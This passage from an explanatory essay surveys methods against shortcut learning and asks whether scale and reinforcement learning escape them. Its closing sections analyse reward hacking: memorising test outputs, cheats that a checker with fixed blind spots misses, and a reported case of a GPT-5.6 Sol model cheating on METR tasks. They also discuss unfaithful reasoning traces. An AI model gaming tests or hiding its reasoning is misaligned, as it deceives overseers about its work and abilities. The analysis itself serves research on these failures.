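| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.76 |

The penalty is zero for the last predictor, even though it uses colour, because multiplying its outputs by any number other than 1 would increase its error in both environments. The full IRM condition would exclude this predictor, because a more flexible classifier could improve on it differently in each environment. Shape has the larger weight in all three predictors, so they assign the same labels and only their confidence gets worse.

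IRMv1's performance also depends heavily on the method used to solve its optimisation problem. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), Huh and Baidya tested it on two versions of the coloured digits. With one method, its log loss was 0.69 in training and testing on both versions, the same as giving each label a probability of 50%. With another, its test loss on the easier version fell to 0.47, compared with 0.73 for ERM. Their proposed alternative objective reached 0.29.

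### ERM in a fair comparison

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both worked on IRM, compared nine algorithms on seven datasets that each contain several domains, or environments. They used their test suite, DomainBed, to test all the algorithms under the same conditions, whereas earlier papers had differed in their datasets, architectures and ways of choosing settings. Carefully implemented ERM matched the state of the art on every dataset.

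They also argue that an algorithm for new domains is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose between trained models. With the coloured digits, for example, an engineer who picked the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training environments would choose ERM (87.4%) over IRM (70.8%), even though the ERM model fails on the test data. Picking the IRM model requires information from outside the training environments, and a method can look better than ERM simply because its developers used more of this information.

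The comparison covers the methods and networks of 2020, not later ones. Researchers have continued to extend IRM, for instance to unlabelled data in *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025).

### Labels for the misleading cue

Designers who already suspect a cue can use it to divide the training data into groups. In Waterbirds, the photographs of birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, the groups are the four combinations of bird and background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replace the average loss with the loss in the worst group:

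minimise over θ the largest of R̂₁(θ), R̂₂(θ), …, R̂ₘ(θ),

where R̂_g is the average loss on the training examples in group g. They call this group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. If 95% of birds are on a matching background, a rule that looks only at the background has an average error of 5% but an error of 100% in the mismatched groups. A rule that recognises the bird and is wrong 10% of the time in every group loses under ERM and wins under group DRO.

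A network large enough to memorise the mismatched birds has no training error in any group, so it satisfies both objectives. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs in Waterbirds show a waterbird on land, which makes them easy to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried to prevent a perfect fit by strongly penalising large weights or stopping training early. The table shows accuracy on the Waterbirds test images.

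| Training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

When a network can't fit every example, group DRO preserves accuracy on the rare groups that ERM would lose. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO brings no improvement if the network fits the training data perfectly. Their worst-group results under standard training support this for the celebrity photographs, where both methods classified 41.1% correctly, but not for Waterbirds, where group DRO was 17 points better.

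The choice of groups matters as much as the objective. With the two training environments of the coloured digits as groups, group DRO would still produce a model that relies on colour, because colour predicts the wrong label for 20% of images in its worse environment, while shape does so for 25% in both. If the images were grouped by label and colour together, a model using only colour would misclassify every image in two of the four groups. The method therefore requires someone to identify the cue and label every training example with it.

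Other methods try to find the difficult groups automatically, usually by training one network and giving more weight to the examples it gets wrong. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) points out that these methods used validation data with many examples from the rare groups to choose their settings. The methods therefore still needed some information about groups, though less than group DRO.

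### What ERM had already learned

A network that classifies a bird by its background might never have learned what the bird looks like, or might have learned it but given it too little weight. To find out which, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks by ERM on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on birds against a plain grey background.

| Backgrounds in the training images | Worst group, normal test images | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
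|---|---|---|
| Match the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Match the bird 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Always match the bird | 38.4% | 94% |
| Always grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never seen a mismatched background recognised the birds almost as well as one trained on birds alone. Its score for each label was roughly the sum of contributions from the bird and the background. If a waterbird adds 2 to the score for "waterbird" and a land background subtracts 3, the total is −1 and the label is wrong. Without the background, the score is 2 and the label is right.

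This suggests retraining only the network's last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the features from the layers before it. Kirichenko and colleagues do this with a small set of new images in which the background does not predict the bird. They report that this matches or beats more elaborate methods on standard tests. Reusing images from the original training set worked much less well.

The Waterbirds result could be largely due to pretraining, since the networks had already been trained on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained networks from scratch on pairs of stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy digit on top and a harder picture below. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could identify the harder picture almost as well as a network trained only on the harder pictures. When the digit always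 matched, the original networks got every image in the worst group wrong. A new last layer could still identify the harder picture if it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but did much worse with cars and trucks.

ERM's shortcuts therefore often come from how the network weights its features, and only sometimes from features it failed to learn. Retraining the last layer is still ERM, but on a better sample. In the table above, ordinary training on balanced backgrounds reached 91.9% in the worst group without a new objective. Much of the gain comes from the additional information about the cue, whether it enters through the loss or the choice of images.

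### Learning several rules and choosing one

When every training example fits both the shortcut and the intended rule, the data contain no rare group for a training method to protect. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it, so a network may learn to detect the drain and miss patients who haven't been treated yet. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose learning several rules that fit the labelled data and using data from the target setting to choose among them.

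Their network has one shared body and several heads, each of which makes its own prediction. All the heads learn to fit the labelled data. They also receive unlabelled target examples, on which training makes their predictions as statistically independent of one another as possible. The loss is

One method trains a model with several heads to minimise Σᵢ (error of head i on labelled data) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ (mutual information between heads i and j on target data) + λ₂ Σᵢ (penalty on head i for an implausible mix of labels).

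Mutual information measures how much one prediction reveals about another. Suppose the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, while the target pictures contain all four combinations equally often. If two heads both classify by background, their mutual information on the target pictures is ln 2, or 0.69. If one classifies by animal and the other by background, it is zero. Rewarding disagreement instead would not help, because a head could reverse the other's answers while using the same feature, which would leave the mutual information at 0.69.

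The method then selects the target examples on which the heads differ most, and a person labels them to choose a head. A single picture of a cow on sand could be enough to choose between the two heads, although the experiments used 16 labels by default. On data in which the shortcut always matched the label, four target labels gave better results than two fine-tuning methods achieved with 128. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was more than 15% higher than with earlier methods when nobody used background labels to choose the settings.

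Teney and colleagues also trained models that relied on different features, but without target data. Lee and colleagues use target data to focus on the differences that will matter in deployment. This works only if the target data contain examples that separate the rules. If the target data showed only cows on grass and camels on sand, the heads would have no useful disagreements to learn, however many pictures there were.

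The intended rule must also fit the training data about as well as the shortcut. It doesn't on the coloured digits, where the shape rule is wrong for 25% of training images and the colour rule for only 15%. Minimising training error would therefore push every head towards colour.

### Which limits remain

| Method | Extra information | Underspecification | Shortcuts | Missing causal representations |
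|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | Labelled data from several environments | Narrows the choice if the environments are varied enough | Can remove a cue whose link to the label varies between environments | Can favour direct causes, but need not separate them inside the model |
| Group DRO | A group label for every training example | Excludes models that do badly in a named group | Reduces reliance on a named cue | Not addressed |
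| Last-layer retraining | A small set in which the cue doesn't predict the label | Narrows the choice of last layer only | Reduces reliance on the cue if the network has learned the intended features | Not addressed |
| Diversify and disambiguate | Unlabelled target data and a few labels | Finds several fitting models and selects one | Helps only if the intended rule fits the training data about as well | Not addressed |

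Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) comes closest to dealing with missing causal representations, but Bing and colleagues proved that a predictor can be invariant across environments while its internal variables still mix the causal variables together.

These methods depend heavily on the training environments, as the storm forecast example shows. A barometer predicts storms equally well in every town where nobody touches it, so IRM would keep it as an invariant feature. Group DRO would find no group in which the barometer misleads, and independent heads would have no examples on which to separate the needle from the air pressure. IRM could discard the barometer only if the training data included a town where someone had intervened, for example by moving the needle at random, so that the link between needle and storms varied between towns.

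## Do larger models and reinforcement learning escape these limits?

Developers of large models rarely label misleading cues by hand. They train bigger networks on broader data, still by ERM, and then apply reinforcement learning. This might remove the three limits, confine them to situations too rare to appear in the training data, or move them into the reward that reinforcement learning maximises. Average scores are a poor guide to which has happened, because they rise whether a failure disappears or only becomes rarer, and a model that exploits a flaw in its reward also scores well.

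### The argument that scale cannot help

A model is causally confused if it is wrong about which parts of its surroundings affect which others. Some researchers argue that training on a fixed dataset will leave even very large models causally confused.

Their argument starts with hidden causes. Suppose a model sees whether a patient has a cough, but not whether there is a flu epidemic. During an epidemic, 80% of coughing patients have flu, and at other times 10% do. If a share p of the coughing patients in the training data came during an epidemic, the prediction with the lowest risk is

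0.8p + 0.1(1 − p).

With p = 0.5 this is 45%. In a new clinic where p = 0.1, the right figure is 17%, and more records from the old clinics would only make the 45% estimate more precise. Adding records from the new clinic doesn't solve the problem either, because pooling equal numbers of coughing patients from both places gives 31%, which is wrong for each. To get both right, the model would need to be told which clinic each record came from.

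A model trained on records can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose that, given the information a language model has, a patient is equally likely to have illness A or illness B. In the model's training text, doctors who had examined their patients named the right illness 90% of the time. If the model writes "A" and then treats that word as it would treat a doctor's, it will assign A a probability of 90%. The correct probability is still 50%, because the word came from the model's own intervention and adds no information about the patient.

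*Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress*, an undated blog post, describes the same gap. A base model learns P(X | Y) by predicting a static dataset from the internet. To interact well with users and the world, it needs P(X | do(A)), the distribution of what follows from its own action A. The post suggests that developers may have been scaling the wrong thing, but it doesn't claim that scale can't help.

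### Can broad data break the false correlations?

The clinic example assumes that the model can neither see the epidemic nor infer it, but real inputs contain more than a single yes-or-no feature. If the record includes a date, or a note that three other family members are ill, a network can learn to predict 80% in some cases and 10% in others without anyone labelling the clinics. The claim that ERM can never learn the right answer without such labels therefore holds only where the input contains no information about the hidden cause.

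Broad data also contain exceptions to most cues. Suppose a cue gives the wrong answer in one text in ten million. A dataset of a million texts will probably contain no exceptions, while a dataset of ten billion will contain about a thousand, perhaps enough for a large model to learn when the cue fails. On this account, scale confines failures to increasingly rare cases, but it can't correct a model's reliance on a cue that never fails in the data, such as the reading of a barometer that nobody has ever touched.

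Another reply is that people learn most of their science from books rather than from their own experiments. A language model's training text contains general lessons, such as that correlation is not causation, and specific ones, such as that the moon causes tides. A model that learns them will predict such text better, so the training loss rewards some causal analysis. Sceptics accept this but doubt that a model will reliably apply what it can state. Discarding a spurious correlation also doesn't lower the loss if the correlation helps elsewhere in the data. The model may learn both the correlation and the mechanism, and the training data don't determine which it will use in an unfamiliar situation.

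Developers could also keep training the model on data from where it is deployed. ERM on new records would move the clinic model from 45% to 17%, and it would do well until the next epidemic, when it would be wrong again. Continual training can therefore hide causal confusion without removing it. How much of the confusion remains in large models is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

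### Better models on familiar data are usually better elsewhere

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and tested each on images from the training distribution and images from a different one. They plotted the two accuracies on a probit scale, which maps each percentage to a point on a bell curve and so stretches the range near 100%. The models fell almost exactly on a straight line for many distribution shifts.

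| Training images | O.o.d. test images | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new test set built in the same way (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes from another source (CINIC-10) | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

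Models can fall on a line and still lose accuracy on the new images. If the new images lowered every model by 0.8 on the probit scale, a model with 90% i.i.d. accuracy would score 68% on them, and one with 99% would score 94%. The loss shrinks as i.i.d. accuracy rises, but it doesn't vanish. In experiments that varied a model's size, its training time or the amount of i.i.d. data, these changes moved the model along the line, not off it.

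This result and the finding by D'Amour and colleagues that i.i.d. scores are a poor guide to stress-test performance can both hold. D'Amour and colleagues compared copies of a model with almost equal accuracy, whereas Miller and colleagues compared models across a wide range of accuracy. A line can fit that whole range closely even if models with the same i.i.d. accuracy perform differently on shifted data. Scale doesn't necessarily remove those differences, since copies of the large BiT classifier varied more on images with changed contrast than copies of the smaller ResNet-50.

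For some distribution shifts, the linear relationship between i.i.d. accuracy and accuracy on shifted data does not hold. On slides of breast tissue, models with 95% accuracy for familiar hospitals had between about 50% (chance) and 95% accuracy for a new one. The spread remained after Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each model, so random seeds don't explain it. Strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) reduced the spread without eliminating it, and pretraining on ImageNet did not make i.i.d. accuracy a better predictor of accuracy for the new hospital. The relationship was also less regular when they added random noise to the CIFAR-10 images.

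Accuracy on shifted data rises in a clean line with i.i.d. accuracy when the shift changes the camera, the place or the source of the images. None of these shifts reverses a strong cue. The colour cue does reverse in the coloured-digits test, and there the model with the higher i.i.d. accuracy did far worse. The line is therefore good evidence that general improvements carry over to moderately different data, but it doesn't show that scale removes shortcuts.

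Higher accuracy can also come with features that are less useful for new tasks. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) examined 20 ImageNet architectures for which a public library offers older weights and newer, more accurate ones. They kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new linear classifier on classes the network had never seen. For some architectures, the older weights did better. In those cases, the older network's features for a single class also varied in more directions, which Chou and colleagues read as a sign that the newer network had overspecialised. They tested new classes rather than familiar classes in a new setting, so their result qualifies the line but doesn't refute it.

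### What CLIP owes to its training images

More data of the same kind tends to improve out-of-distribution accuracy only as much as the gain in in-distribution accuracy predicts, but different data can improve it further. The best-known example is CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions from the internet. It recognises sketches and cartoons far better than networks trained on ImageNet photographs. An obvious explanation is that the internet is full of sketches and cartoons, so these tests are not really out-of-distribution for CLIP.

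To test this, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues retrained a small version of CLIP, with about 150 million parameters, on filtered data in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They started with about 200 million captioned images from the web and added the ImageNet training photographs. They then removed every web image that resembled a test image more closely than any ImageNet photograph did, so the remaining images were no more similar to the test images than ImageNet was.

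| Web images removed | Number removed | ImageNet photographs | Sketches | Art and other renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Those too similar to the sketches | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Those too similar to the renditions | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Those too similar to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

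CLIP lost about a tenth of its accuracy on sketches. An ImageNet network with the same accuracy on photographs would be expected to score about 14% on sketches, so CLIP kept an advantage of about 30 percentage points.

Near-copies of the test images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's robustness. The experiment does not show that CLIP can generalise from photographs to sketches, because the filter left many sketches in the training data. It might remove a sketch of a dog that resembled a test image but keep sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on sketched cats and photographed dogs could recognise a sketched dog, which is a question about compositional generalisation. They also decline to call any version of their test truly out-of-distribution, because nobody can say exactly where the domain of sketches ends. Sketches that are absent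 from ImageNet are present but less common in CLIP's training data, so CLIP's success fits the view that broad data make failures rarer.

### Larger networks that imitate players

Imitation learning tests the argument about causal confusion more directly, because the network has to act. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters to play 3D video games from more than 8,300 hours of human play. The recordings have 20 frames per second, so a player who changes keys twice a second repeats the previous action in 18 of them. A network that copies the previous action would therefore be right 90% of the time without using the images. Copying in this way is the same error as relying on the dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes.

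In a toy problem, deeper networks and more data produced policies that relied more on the true causes of the player's actions. Yue and colleagues report a similar pattern in their large models as they increased the number of parameters and training steps. With little data, and without a separate small network for choosing keys and mouse movements, the networks clearly relied on correlates of the player's actions instead of their causes. The team conclude that scaling the model and data is one practical solution.

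This is the best direct evidence against the claim that scale can't help. However, the training was not purely passive, because up to 1% of the data came from sessions in which a trained network played and a person took over when it got stuck. Those recordings included situations that the network's own actions had created. Play also didn't improve consistently as the policies became more causal. In a hovercraft race, the four model sizes averaged 42, 37, 44 and 37 seconds per lap, from smallest to largest. In a simple shooting game, their hits minus hits received were 24, 21, 28 and 37. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so the race results may hide a trend.

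### Shortcuts in language models

Language models still learn shortcuts when the shortcuts work on their training data. Most experiments that show exactly how this happens use tiny models, because the researchers have to control every training example.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, trained a transformer with 3.2 million parameters on three tasks. One was to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10. In 70% of the training examples the label followed a shortcut and depended only on whether the first number was at least 5. In the other 30% it followed the true rule. After ordinary training, accuracy averaged 68.8% over the three tasks and the robustness score was 19.4%. Filtering the training data raised accuracy to 74.7% and robustness to 54.6%.

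ERM was almost bound to produce this result. For 6 + 2, the shortcut gives "yes" but the true rule gives "no". If 70% of the labels for such sums follow the shortcut, "yes" has the lowest risk, and a larger network or more examples with the same mix of labels would not change that. Cao and colleagues' experiment mainly shows what a small network does when most of its training labels follow a shortcut, although they present the results as a problem of reasoning in large language models.

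In another experiment a model could skip the reasoning it had just written. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, used transformers with three layers and, going by their dimensions, fewer than a million parameters. Each example has a problem, one written step and an answer, in arithmetic where numbers wrap around after 96:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

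A model can calculate the answer from the written step or directly from the problem. To find out which it does, the researchers replaced the 18 in the written step with a random number and checked whether the answer changed. They also added errors to the training data by altering either a number in the problem or the 18.

When the training data contained no errors, models could fit it perfectly either by using the written step or by working directly from the problem. They used the written step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, because reaching the answer takes one operation from the step and two from the problem. This bias often produces shortcuts, but here it favoured the intended method. Models trained on problems with three operations were even more faithful to the written step, as this explanation predicts.

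The models began to ignore the written step once its error rate passed a threshold that depended on the error rate in the problems. Suppose the step is wrong in 10% of examples and the problem is wrong in 1%. A model that relies on the step can be right about 90% of the time, and one that works directly from the problem about 99%. Training therefore favours skipping the step, but the written reasoning then no longer explains the model's answers, which matters to anyone who reads it to check the model.

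Removing shortcuts from the data is difficult. In the logic problems that Vompa and Tammet gave to eight-layer transformers, the correlation between how often a conclusion was mentioned and whether it was provable was 0.43. They reduced it to 0.08 by adding pairs, but warn that a non-linear model may still exploit subtler patterns.

These experiments can't show how common shortcuts are in models thousands of times larger. In the tests of causal reasoning described earlier, GPT-5.2 failed a question after one word was removed, so small, irrelevant changes can still affect a large model trained with far more data. This failure shows that the limits remain, but it doesn't establish how rare such failures have become.

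### What changes when the model acts

Reinforcement learning trains a model on how the environment responds to the model's own actions, which no existing dataset records. The model chooses its actions from what it observes plus random sampling, so a hidden cause of the outcome can affect the action only through those observations.

The drug that doctors gave mainly to patients with high blood pressure looked helpful in the records, although giving it to everyone would lower survival. An agent that chose treatments at random would discover this harm and, if rewarded for patient survival, would learn to withhold the drug. A model trained to imitate the doctors would keep prescribing it.

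A reinforcement learning agent learns only about the actions it tries and the environment it tries them in. A language model rewarded for correct mathematics learns which steps lead to correct answers, but nothing new about medicine. It also starts from the answers that pretraining made probable. A 2025 study by Wu and Choi found that reinforcement learning mostly preserves the range of problems a base model can solve and does little to extend it. Vompa and Tammet, who cite the study, observed the same in their own experiments.

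Models can also experiment after training, without any change to their weights. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 suggests they have become better at this, though the scores don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of scale or software.

### When the reward accepts a shortcut

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Suppose they want an agent to keep a room cool and reward it for a low thermometer reading. The agent may discover that putting ice on the thermometer earns the reward. It has correctly learned how ice affects the reading, so it is not causally confused. An agent with worse causal knowledge might never have found this trick.

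Reinforcement learning on programming tasks offers many opportunities for shortcuts. If the reward depends on three tests of a sorting program, a program that stores the three correct outputs gets the same reward as one that sorts. The tests can't distinguish the two programs, just as an i.i.d. test may not distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution, so the model may learn whichever it finds more easily.

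How often a trained model cheats depends partly on how often it cheated before training. If training includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model, the theoretical optimum gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). So if cheating and solving a task earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities does not change. The table applies this to invented starting rates, with a reward of 1 for passing the tests and β = 0.1. "Real" means a genuine solution.

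| Tasks and checks | Before training: real / cheat / fail | At the optimum: real / cheat / fail |
|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks, no check for cheating | 20% / 2% / 78% | 91% / 9% / under 0.1% |
| Harder tasks, no check for cheating | 0.1% / 2% / 97.9% | 5% / 95% / 0.2% |
| Harder tasks, each cheat has a 50% chance of detection | 0.1% / 2% / 97.9% | 85% / 11% / 4% |
| Harder tasks, the checker always catches one half of the cheats and never the other | 0.1% / 2% / 97.9% | 9% / 91% / 0.4% |

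Without a check, cheating becomes dominant where the model could rarely solve the task to begin with. A total pass rate near 100% would hide this. The last two rows have the same detection rate before training but opposite results. Random checks lower the expected reward of every cheat, while a checker with a fixed blind spot leaves full reward for the cheats it misses, so training concentrates on those. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but the example shows why a reward that catches most of a model's current shortcuts can still select for the ones it misses.

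### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sums up a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR fits a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time).

In June 2026 METR published a time-horizon measurement for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR regards neither figure as robust.

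A moderate amount of cheating can produce a gap this wide. Suppose a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks and 55% of eight-hour tasks without cheating. The curve then falls to 50% at about 11 hours. If counting cheats as successes raises the two rates to 90% and 80%, the curve flattens and reaches 50% at about 280 hours. The longest tasks in this example take eight hours, so the larger figure is an extrapolation to tasks 35 times as long.

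METR's result is good evidence that a leading model exploited flaws in its tests often enough to change the conclusion about what it can do. It is less direct evidence that part of the problem has moved to the reward, because METR scored the model after training and did not see which behaviour had been rewarded during training. The model could have learned to exploit flaws from reinforcement learning or from its pretraining text, or worked out how to do so during the test. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, on tasks in which they had planted flaws.
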